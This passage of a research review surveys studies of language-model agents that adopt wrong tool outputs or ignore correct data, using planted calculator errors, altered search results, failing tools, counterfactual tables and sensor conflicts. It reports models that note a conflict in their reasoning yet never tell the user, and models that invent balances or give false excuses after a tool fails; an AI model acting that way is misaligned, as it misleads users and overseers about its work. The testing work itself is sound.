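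Being able to solve a problem also did little to stop a model from adopting the wrong number. Qwen3-30B could solve only about two thirds of the problems, and its adoption rate was 52.2% both overall and on the problems it could solve. Knowledge helped somewhat more when the researchers altered web search results instead, where adoption averaged 68.0% and the override rate was 56.4%. For document summaries written by a second model, adoption averaged 40.1% and the override rate was 26.8%.

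### Which errors the models caught

Whether the wrong number had the correct sign made the largest difference. When the error was small, models adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

How often models adopted the wrong number also depended on the operation: 13.0% of the time for addition and 15.8% for remainders, but 42.7% for multiplication, 48.0% for powers and 57.1% for logarithms. Models probably catch errors in sums because they can do most sums without working through steps.

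Half of the wrong powers were negative, and seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of all the wrong powers. A positive number raised to any power is positive, so these rates would fit a model that rejects every negative result and accepts nearly all the others. For logarithms, gpt-oss-120b adopted every wrong number, including those with the wrong sign. A logarithm can be negative, so a minus sign there doesn't look like a mistake. A profit margin can also be negative, so an agent that reviews Brindle Foods can't rely on the sign to detect a fault.

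These rates depend on the task. The team also gave seven models 871 word problems from a benchmark called GSM-Hard, with small errors in the tool's results that never changed the sign. On average, the models adopted the wrong number 21.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for bare arithmetic when the error kept the sign.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

One comparison gave six of the models the same small errors in different places. The models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of runs when the code executor returned it, 1.8% when the user's message stated it, and 3.8% when it appeared under the heading "Context".

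For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the wrong information came from a tool or the user. Models adopted wrong search results in 75.4% of runs when a tool returned them and 77.4% when the user pasted them in. For summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 36.7%.

The conditions also differed in more than the source of the number. The prompt for the code executor includes the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the prompt for runs without a tool includes "Solve the problem yourself". In the search version, the team used the no-tool prompt whenever the information came from the user. If they did the same for arithmetic, the models were instructed to delegate in the tool condition and to calculate in the user condition. In the tool condition, the model had also written the code itself, and correct code is a good reason to believe its output, whereas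 the user gave a number with nothing to support it.

The models took the user's number into account. When it was correct, their accuracy was about 97%, compared with about 86% for the same six models with no number. They seem to have worked the problem out and used the number as a check. In the tool condition, they may often have skipped the working.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *MemToC*, a test with factual questions. They gave five small open models the same value either as a tool return or as a passage of retrieved text. When the value was wrong and the model didn't know the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 points less often from a passage, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Qwen and Llama also followed correct values less often from a passage, by 25 and 12 points,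 so part of the effect was a general drop in how often they used the value, right or wrong. Presenting a value as a tool's output can therefore be enough to make some models more likely to use it. This probably doesn't explain the whole 38-point gap in the arithmetic test. The rest most likely comes from the instructions, because Sun and colleagues' models copied wrong numbers that were merely printed in the prompt, and that prompt told them to refer to the tool's output.

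### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

Models often detected that something was wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, nearly every model made more calls when the code executor returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones. Reasoning traces give more direct evidence. The smaller of two Qwen reasoning models adopted a small error in 355 runs. Its trace mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs (87.9%) and the correct value in 259 (73.0%), but it never warned the user in its final answer. The larger model adopted a small error in 173 runs. Its trace mentioned a conflict in 166 of them (96.0%) and the correct value in 111 (64.2%), and its final answer warned the user in 12.

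The share of traces labeled as containing a conflict somewhat overstates how often the model recognized the error, because the label also covers complaints about rounding or formatting. The presence of the correct value in a trace is stronger evidence, and in most of these runs the model wrote down that value before reporting the wrong one.

Only 4.1% and 13.8% of traces from the two GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict, but OpenAI releases summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. These models may have detected conflicts less often, or the summaries may have left out mentions of them.

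Across the arithmetic and search tests, models warned the user in 4.2% of the answers in which they adopted the wrong value. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, on search questions. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 answers in which a model had followed a tool's wrong result, and the readers found no mention of the disagreement.

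A loan officer who reads only the final sentence would therefore almost never learn that the agent had doubts. The doubts sometimes appear in the trace, and a later section discusses whether monitoring can catch them there. Another section describes the reverse case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong answer with its own.

### Is it a mistake to defer to a calculator?

Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, and models sometimes do, so deferring to the calculator is usually the right policy. Suppose an agent solves 93% of problems by itself, the calculator is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the agent is right in about 0.09% of problems (0.93 × 0.001), and only the calculator is right in about 7% (0.07 × 0.999). When they disagree, then, the calculator is right about 75 times as often as the agent. An agent that always deferred to the calculator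 would do badly in an experiment that alters every return, but very well in ordinary use.

Whether the agent should trust the calculator over itself depends on how often the calculator is wrong. If the calculator were wrong 10% of the time, only the agent would be right in 9.3% of problems and only the calculator in 6.3%, so the agent should prefer its own answer when they disagree. But each problem in the Seoul experiment was a separate run, so the agent could not learn from earlier problems that the tool was faulty.

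People defer to calculators too. In *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis gave college students an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers, which in one study were 15% too high. They checked whether students reported suspicion, overrode the answer or repeated the calculation, and describe the students' use of the calculator as uncritical.

To judge deference fairly, a test has to include cases in which the tool is right and the model is wrong. Varlamov and colleagues built theirs that way. They asked each model 542 factual questions without a tool and recorded whether its answer was right. Then they asked again with a tool return that they knew to be right or wrong. These are the ranges for the four models with training in following instructions, as of August 2026:

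| Answer from memory | Tool return | Behaviour | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 6.5–17.1% |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool | 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% |

The models followed the tool at similar rates whether it was right or wrong. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly in a single test, keeping a right answer in 21% of cases and following a correct tool in 96%.

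It is reasonable, though, for such small models to defer heavily to tools. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right from memory on about 162 of 540 questions, or 30%, so it should side with any tool that is right more often than that, unless it can tell which of its own answers are reliable. The test required a best guess even when the model was unsure, so some of the correct answers it abandoned were probably lucky guesses. The questions were mostly about names, places and dates, so the exact rates may not apply to financial figures.

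The defence is weaker for the arithmetic results. The weighting formula with a broken tool shows that an agent should trust a tool less when its return is implausible. In the Seoul experiment, errors of up to a hundredfold lowered average adoption only from 35.5% to 24.5%, and GPT-5.4 Nano still adopted more than half of them. A calculator that returns a negative result for a power of a positive base must be wrong, however reliable it usually is. Even an agent with good reason to side with the tool could have told the user that its own calculation gave a different result.

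### Agents that could have checked

Agents can often check a suspicious number. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered what a tool returned about a table but left the table correct and available to the agent. For example, an agent might ask which store had the highest revenue and receive the right amount with the wrong store's name. The numerical tables had only 4 to 12 rows, so the agent could easily reread them.

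In tests with a GPT model on 118 tasks, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 points, depending on the agent framework. On a set of 34 numerical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 100% to 68% in one framework and from 97% to 85% in another. GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 100% to 32% in the first and from 97% to 62% in the second. The choice of framework therefore seems to affect over-trust about as much as the choice between these two models.

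In the main experiment, Tao and Yin altered only one return, so an agent could get clean data by trying again. A second attempt recovered much of the loss, even with no instruction to verify anything. When they altered later returns as well, some agents checked the number and still adopted the wrong answer.

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also altered a single result, in 31 mathematics problems. Their prompt told the models to use tools instead of working by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. When the software made each model review its work before submitting, both returned to 100%. When the models could choose whether to call a fresh copy of themselves as a reviewer, accuracy was about 80%, largely because they called it in only 7 of 54 trials.

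The perfect score with a compulsory review warrants some caution because the problems were easy enough to do without a tool, each group had fewer than 30 trials, and the fault was temporary. In 11 of the 55 compulsory reviews, the model just repeated the same call and received the true value. In the Seoul experiment, repeating the call to the code executor would have returned the same wrong number.

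The Seoul team tested stronger models only on search, with 90 questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the planted answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of the cases where they received it. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. These results show that stronger models are susceptible to planted search answers, but not how often they would accept a wrong sum.

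### Prompts and reliability labels

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the team tried three instructions. "Compare" asks the model to set the result beside what it knows and what it can work out. "Verify" asks for one different kind of check if there is a conflict. "Disclose" asks the model to tell the user about competing values. These are the adoption rates for small errors from the code executor:

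| Model | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.4% | 53.3% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.6% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 48.8% | 23.7% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 4.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Mean | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

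The Compare and Verify instructions each reduced how often models adopted the calculator's wrong number by about a quarter on average, and neither lowered accuracy when the calculator worked. But the instruction that worked best for GPT-5.4 Mini did little for GPT-5.4 Nano, and vice versa, so developers would have to test the wording on the model they use.

Instructions to be sceptical can also make a model reject good information. On search questions, the Compare instruction cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5% when the results were correct. Varlamov and colleagues found a similar problem when they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge which source was more likely to be correct. The model kept right answers 32 percentage points more often, but it followed correct tools 9 points less often and declined to answer after an explicit tool error 54 points less often. An instruction to abstain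 and report any disagreement cut its use of correct tools from 88% to 24%.

The Seoul team tested reliability labels only on search results. They labeled every altered result and told the models to consider the label. When the label was "low", models adopted the wrong answer 70.3% of the time on average, down from 75.4%. The rate was 71.5% with a reliability score of 0.10 and 73.7% with a score of 0.95. The labels had no clear effect when the models weren't told to consider them.

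### Training and steering

Further training did little better. The Seoul team trained three models on search questions in several ways. The most consistent method was direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to prefer the one that doesn't adopt the wrong value. It lowered adoption of wrong values in all three models, by 4.7 points at most. In gpt-oss-20b, ordinary training on examples of successful tool use raised adoption by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 11.0 points when the tool returned correct results. The training sets were small, with 327 pairs for preference optimization, so larger ones might work better.

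Varlamov and colleagues had one clearer success, with Gemma-2-9b. After training on example answers, it kept its right answers 17.0 percentage points more often when the tool returned a wrong number, and it followed correct returns 5.6 points more often. The same training made Mistral-7B keep its right answers 41.8 points more often but follow correct returns 27.6 points less often, so a test with only wrong returns would have made Mistral look like the bigger success.

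Finally, the Seoul team examined the internal activations of three models that had accepted a number from the code executor. A simple classifier that read the activations just after the return separated correct numbers from wrong ones with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the activations contained some trace of the error even when the model went on to adopt it. But the wrong numbers included reversed signs and very large errors, so the classifier may have partly detected that a number looked odd.

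The team then tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it writes. They took the pattern from the average difference in activations between wrong and correct returns. On 100 problems with wrong returns, mild steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of the wrong number from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. The strongest steering cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy fell to 2%, and accuracy with a working tool fell from 100% to 10%. For Gemma-4-31B, mild steering lowered adoption by 3 points and accuracy by 10.

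### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also return a normal status but no usable value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with 1,024 questions about invented internal systems, such as the balance of a particular bank account. The model had to call a tool that always failed. In one case, the tool returned a status of "ok" with "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. To answer honestly, the model had to say that the service returned something unreadable. The researchers counted a reply as fabrication if it gave an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or gave "#Zx!!" as the balance. They also counted false excuses as dishonest, such as the model saying it had no access to account balances.

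The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the returned value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what came back:

| Tool return | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, with status "error" | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable value | 23.3% |
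| Out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

All the returns except server errors and timeouts had the status "ok". The model reported the failure honestly when the tool declared it, but did much worse when it had to infer the failure. The 45.3% for redacted values includes replies that passed on the word "REDACTED" as if it were the answer, so it isn't a rate of invented figures alone. A user would notice that error much more easily than a made-up balance.

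Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar gap for wrong values. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In the Seoul experiment, by contrast, reasoning versions of Qwen adopted fewer small errors. Kraishan measured whether agents noticed failures, while the Seoul experiment measured whether models adopted errors, and the Qwen traces show that noticing an error can be very different from rejecting it.

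To handle missing values, Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned nothing usable. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the return, without giving it a way to declare failure, left the rate at 6.54%. Every call in the test failed, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value.

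The researchers also suggest having the software turn disguised failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. Software can do this for an empty field or "#Zx!!", but it can't detect a flipped sign like Brindle's unless it has another source to compare the number with.

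## Experiments in which correct data contradict expectation

In the experiments with planted errors, models went wrong by following the tool. To study under-use, researchers give a model correct data that conflicts with what it learned in training or with what a user claims. Brindle Foods' correct margin of -4.3%, after years of small profits, would be an example.

### Football tables with altered facts

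Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built a test called ContraTable from two databases about the football transfer market. The original contains real facts about countries, clubs and players. The counterfactual version has the same tables and links between them, but Wang and Liu swapped familiar facts, such as countries' capitals and clubs' home countries, and slightly changed players' heights and dates of birth. They didn't change the transfer and match records. The prompt tells the model to use only the tables, so an answer is correct if it matches them, even when it is false in the real world.

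In an invented example in the same style, the country table gives Lisbon as the capital of Spain, Rome as the capital of Portugal, Paris as the capital of Italy and Madrid as the capital of France. The club table places Real Madrid in Italy. The transfer table correctly records that Kylian Mbappé joined Real Madrid in July 2024.

ContraTable has 214 matched questions at three levels of difficulty:

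- Level 1 (61 questions) requires reading one row of one table. What is the capital of Spain? According to the table, it is Lisbon.
- Level 2 (79 questions) requires linking tables. What is the capital of the country where Real Madrid plays? The club table leads to Italy, and the country table gives Italy's capital as Paris.
- Level 3 (74 questions) requires working out which rows matter. What is the capital of the country where Mbappé's club played on 1 January 2025? The model has to sort Mbappé's transfers by date, pick the last one before January and then make the same two lookups. The answer is again Paris.

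In the questions about Real Madrid and Mbappé, a wrong answer can show which steps the model answered from memory. A model that relies entirely on memory answers Madrid. If it uses memory for the club's country, Spain, but the table for Spain's capital, it answers Lisbon. If it uses the table for the club's country, Italy, but memory for Italy's capital, it answers Rome.

The counterfactual gap is a model's accuracy on the original database minus its accuracy on the counterfactual one. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap was 0 points at Level 1, 10.13 at Level 2 and 18.92 at Level 3, where its accuracy fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the most accurate of the ten models, fell from 94.59% to 89.19% at Level 3. These are the gaps for six of the models, in percentage points:

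| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | -1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | -1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4.9 | 31.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 43.0 | 9.5 |

### Does harder reasoning send models back to memory?

Wang and Liu conclude that models are more likely to fall back on what they remember as table reasoning gets harder. GPT-5.4-Mini fits this account, but it is the only one of the ten models whose gap grows at every level. Six models have their largest gap at Level 2, and three weak Llama models have theirs at Level 1. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap is only 8 questions at Level 2 and 14 at Level 3, so the increase between those levels could be due to chance.

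Wang and Liu point out that weaker models already get many Level 3 questions wrong on the original database, so their scores have less room to fall. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of correct answers each model lost. Qwen3.5-9B lost 23% of its correct answers at Level 2 (from 71 to 55) and 16% at Level 3 (from 49 to 41). Of the six models with their largest gap at Level 2, five also have their largest proportional loss there, so limited room to fall doesn't explain the pattern.

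The levels differ both in difficulty and in how often their questions involve altered facts. Level 2 questions often ask directly for a fact that Wang and Liu altered, such as a club's home country. Level 3 questions rely more on transfer records, which Wang and Liu left unchanged. Models may do worst at Level 2 simply because its questions involve the most altered facts.

A gap doesn't prove that a model answered from memory, either. Wang and Liu read the explanations for changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they give no count. They also didn't check how often the wrong answers matched the original database or whether the models knew the real facts, though they plan to do both.

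In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared models' wrong answers with the real-world facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, numbers and dates. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the invented versions. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions matched the real-world fact. Familiar content seems to make a text easier to reason about, even when the model doesn't copy an answer from memory.

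This weakens Wang and Liu's explanation without ruling it out. A model has little to remember about an invented club in an invented country, whereas ContraTable keeps the name Real Madrid. In another test, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers in each article. Accuracy fell until they had replaced about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Mixing real and false facts, as ContraTable does, therefore seems to lower accuracy more than using false facts alone.

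The models in ContraTable also weren't told to reason step by step. They had to give an answer followed by a brief explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had to answer before writing out any lookups. Models would probably do better at Level 3 if they could write out the steps first, but they might still do worse on false facts than on real ones. In MemoReason, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B beat the ordinary version by 15.00 points on real articles and 12.62 on invented ones, so the gap between real and invented articles was slightly larger with reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, that gap was 3.10 points at low reasoning effort and 4.36 at high effort.

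Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, still did worse with invented articles. It answered 95.67% of all MemoReason questions correctly with real articles and 92.30% with invented ones, a 78% increase in its error rate.

Having the model use code to look up the data is a more promising remedy. If a table lists Paris as Italy's capital, the code returns Paris because it uses only the table. The model still has to write the right query and report the result correctly, and Wang and Liu have not yet tested whether it does.

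### Accelerometer readings against a user's word

In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave models a sensor reading and a user's claim that contradicted it. For example, a smartwatch's readings indicated walking while the user reported sitting at a desk. The model had to choose one of four answers. The sensor was right in every case.

The test has 252 conflicts, of which 144 are about physical activity and use measurements such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", an average acceleration along one axis. Another 48 use smart-home event logs that include room names. The remaining 60 use labelled health indicators with a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a usual 65. The paper also gives a total of 576 conflicts, which is the 144 activity items multiplied by the four models. The researchers generated all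 the readings from published statistics, sensor layouts and medical reference ranges instead of recording people.

The four models have between 4 and 35 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all four:

| Type of data | Chose the sensor's answer | Chose the user's answer | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations and rotations | 0–1.6% | 90.0–100% | 0–8.8% |
| Smart-home event logs | 8.3–37.5% | 62.5–91.7% | 0–6.2% |
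| Health indicators | 5.0–55.0% | 0–15.0% | 30.0–83.3% |

(The paper's text puts trust in the user on activity recognition at 88.8% to 100%. The 88.8 appears to be the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's rates for the user and the sensor, not a rate of trust in the user.)

The models followed the user less as the readings became easier to interpret. With health indicators, both Qwen models chose the sensor's answer about half the time and the user's at most 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B also stopped following the user, but they mostly chose an answer that neither source supported.

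The three types of data also come with different tasks, so the format may not be the only cause. To separate the effects of format and task, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same readings as descriptions in words. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across all the data rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, but Qwen3-4B's stayed at 15.1%. Clearer wording can evidently help some models, though both still scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

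### What the two metrics measure

The researchers also measured how much each source affected the model's choice. A model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. Adding a sensor reading or a user's claim to the prompt changes that list, but only certain changes affect which of the four answers the model chooses.

The Context Integration Ratio (CIR) is the size of the part of the change that can affect the answer, divided by the size of the whole change. It leaves out any overall stretching or shrinking of the list, which has no effect on the answer. A ratio of 0 means that the new text cannot affect the answer, and 1 means that all of the change can affect it. In the activity tests, the average ratio was 0.027 to 0.080 for sensor readings and 0.066 to 0.165 for users' claims.

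Zhang and colleagues describe the readings' ratios as close to what a random change would produce, which is about 0.031 in a model with 4,096 numbers in its list. Only Llama-3.1-8B's ratio is that low. By the same formula, the other three models' ratios are about 1.4 to 2.4 times the random level for their size, so the readings had some influence, helpful or not, on their choices.

The Authority Alignment Index (AAI) compares the influence of the sensor with that of the user's claim. It is the sensor's push towards its answer minus the claim's push towards the user's answer, divided by their combined strength. The index ranges from -1, where the claim dominates, to +1, where the sensor does. If both push towards their own answers and the claim pushes nine times as hard, the index is (1 - 9)/10, or -0.8. The average in the activity tests was -0.805.

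In a causal test, the researchers took 802 cases where the model had chosen wrongly and shifted its internal state in the direction that leads from the user's answer to the correct one. This corrected 80.2% of the choices, while random shifts of the same size corrected none. The result confirms that this direction controls the choice, which isn't very surprising, because the researchers calculated it from the weights the model uses to score the answers. The test doesn't explain why the sensor readings had so little influence.

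When the researchers removed the claim's bias toward the wrong answer in the activity tests, accuracy rose from at most 1.6% to between 4.7% and 30.0%. Even then, no model did much better than guessing, and some did much worse.

### Is a model distrusting a reading it can't decode?

Few people could tell from "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801" whether someone was walking. If a model can't either, it is misleading to describe its choice as distrust of the sensor.

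The best check is the models' accuracy with the sensor alone, which Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With no user contradicting the reading, these models scored between 28.6% and 40.5%. Both percentages match whole numbers out of 252, so they appear to include the easier smart-home and health items. Accuracy on raw accelerations alone may well have been lower.

Believing the user is sensible for a model that reads a sensor correctly about three times in ten. People usually know whether they are sitting down, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this user was always wrong. In the weighting formula, the tool's error has to include the model's own error in reading the output, so a model that can't decode a precise instrument's output should give it little weight.

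Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They call the failure "an encoding limitation, not a deliberate credibility judgment" and argue that a system that can't use a correct reading has a serious fault whatever the cause. That is fair, since a health monitor built this way would in effect have no sensor. But the fault is closer to misreading the data than to underusing it, so it needs a different remedy. If the model can't tell what the sensor has measured, asking it to trust the sensor's data won't help, but adding a conventional program that turns accelerations into the word "walking" might.

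The paper's proposed remedy weakens the claim's influence in the layers where that influence matters most. It raised the two models' accuracy on activity recognition to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about the same as guessing, but lowered their accuracy with the sensor alone to between 23.0% and 29.0%.

### Claims against records that a model can read

A better test of trust uses numbers that the model can understand. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) used 100 sales calls from a benchmark and asked models whether each customer was worth pursuing and, if not, why. In one call, the sales representative says an order fits the customer's budget and installation will take a day. The company's records show the order is $1,400 over budget and installation will take three days.

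Seven models that saw only the transcript accepted such false assurances in 87% to 97% of 31 cases, including 93.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. But these models had no price list to check the claim against, so they weren't ignoring any numbers.

Balakavi also gave models the catalogue and compared their judgments of budget and timeline with those of a program that used the same extracted facts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 76% of the cases entirely correctly, compared with 80% for the program, and caught 16 of the 19 budget problems, compared with the program's 17. Claude thus mostly followed the records over a confident claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, judged 43% of the cases entirely correctly, compared with 85% for the program, partly because it reported budget and timeline problems that didn't exist, including in good deals.

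*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found in plain-text tests that models sided more often with an apparently reliable source than with the user when the two disagreed. This is further evidence that the accelerometer results probably don't come from a general habit of believing users.

### Tools against memory

The experiments so far all set up their conflicts in advance. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for conflicts that arise on their own. They took questions from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge and asked seven models each question twice, once telling the model to use only memory and once telling it to use only tools. If the two answers differed, they counted a conflict and asked the model to resolve it.

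Conflicts were most common in mathematics and in science and engineering, and much less common in the humanities and social sciences. On arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, the models' two answers often differed more than 70% of the time. Overall rates ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for tool use. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but its seven rates average 39.9%.)

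Neither source won consistently. The paper explains its measures of bias in two inconsistent ways, but by its formal definitions, these are the shares of conflicts that ended in a wrong answer even though one source had been right:

| Model | Only the tool-based answer was right | Only the answer from memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | 44.3% |
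| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| Groq-Llama-3-8B | 16.4% | 0.2% |
| Watt-8B | 51.4% | 0.0% |

The first four models discarded a correct answer about 40% of the time, whether it came from memory or a tool. They rejected correct tool results about as often as they accepted wrong ones, and did only slightly better than chance. The other three often discarded correct answers from a tool but almost never discarded correct answers from memory.

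Preferring memory was somewhat justified for those three models, because a tool-based answer can be wrong if the model chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong input. For QwQ-32B, the answer from memory was the only correct one on 33.4% of all questions, compared with 5.6% for the tool-based answer, so favoring memory is a good policy for that model. The preference was less justified for GPT-4o, whose tool-based answer was the only correct one on 7.2% of questions, compared with 2.7% for its answer from memory.

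Varlamov and colleagues criticize this design because nobody knows in advance which source is right. In their own test, models usually followed a correct tool output over an incorrect memory, which suggests much less under-use. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues had the model choose between two of its own finished answers, whereas Varlamov and colleagues presented a single value as a tool's output.

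### Why the same model can do both

GPT-5.4-Mini has been tested in both kinds of experiment. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, it adopted a broken calculator's small errors about half the time. In ContraTable, it lost a quarter of its correct Level 3 answers when the tables contradicted familiar facts. Models evidently don't rely on all data equally.

Difficulty may explain part of the contrast. A calculator returns a finished answer, which is easier to copy than to check. A Level 3 table requires several lookups, while the model can recall a familiar answer at once. In both cases, the model may give the answer that is easier to reach. This would fit both the small gaps that stronger models had at Level 1 and the Seoul team's finding that models accepted wrong sums much less often than wrong logarithms. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen reasoning models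 often worked out the right value and still reported the calculator's.

The format of the evidence seems to matter too. Models followed the user over a list of accelerations they could barely read. But in the Seoul experiment they almost never adopted a user's wrong number, probably because they could do the arithmetic themselves. When a tool returns a clear label instead of raw readings, models tend to follow the tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) gave agents a program that sorts the items in a network into categories. Among the Qwen2.5 models that could call it, agreement with the program rose from 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

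Plausibility also affects whether models adopt an answer they are given. In the Seoul team's search test, models adopted 68.0% of plausible wrong answers but only 12.6% of wrong answers taken from unrelated questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference between two older results to the quality of the evidence. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when only a name in the passage had been swapped. In a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluently written to support the false answer. A model that discounts implausible values will trust faulty tool results less often, but it will more often underuse correct results that are surprising.

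None of these experiments varied difficulty, format and plausibility separately for the same number, so the relative importance of the three is still a guess. The evidence suggests that the lender's agent is likely to repeat a finished margin from a tool, whether the margin is right or wrong. If the agent has to work out the margin from four quarters of accounts, it is probably more likely to miss a loss that looks out of character for Brindle Foods. Having a program calculate the margin would reduce that risk, but the agent would then depend more on the program and its data being correct.

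## Experiments that shuffle or remove measurements: do research agents use their results?

Most of the experiments so far tested how a model handles a single number or table. A research agent works over several rounds, often five or ten. In each round it proposes experiments, receives the measured outcomes as text and is supposed to use them to choose the next experiments. But an agent may find good candidates from what it already knows about the subject, without using the outcomes. To find out whether the outcomes helped, researchers run the agent again with the outcomes shuffled or removed. If it does just as well, the real outcomes did not help it.

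### An example with four genes

Suppose an agent is looking for hits, genes that strongly affect how a cell grows. It has tested four genes, and each has two untested relatives. Only the relatives of one tested gene, A1, are hits.

| Gene tested | True score | Shuffled score | Hits among its two relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

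The agent can now test two more genes. It finds two hits if it follows the true scores and tests A1's relatives, but none if it follows the shuffled scores and tests C1's relatives. A random shuffle leaves the top score with A1 a quarter of the time, so this agent would average half a hit over many shuffles.

Suppose a second agent ignores the scores and uses general knowledge to pick one relative of A1 and one of B1. It finds one hit whether the scores are true or shuffled. If the researchers hide the scores, the first agent must also rely on general knowledge, and it finds one hit. Shuffling therefore reduces the first agent's hits more than hiding the scores does, because shuffled scores also mislead it.

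But an unchanged result doesn't prove that the agent ignored the outcomes. If A1's relatives were no more likely to be hits than C1's, an agent could follow the scores and do equally well after a shuffle.

### Agents that did as well with shuffled results

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses which genes to switch off to produce a given change in a cell. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than existing Bayesian optimization methods, which fit a statistical model to the results so far and use its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next experiments.

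Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether this agent learns from its results. They used five published datasets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 were hits. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, and software looked up the outcomes. In the shuffled version, each tested gene received another gene's outcome. These are the average numbers of hits across the five datasets, calculated from the paper's results:

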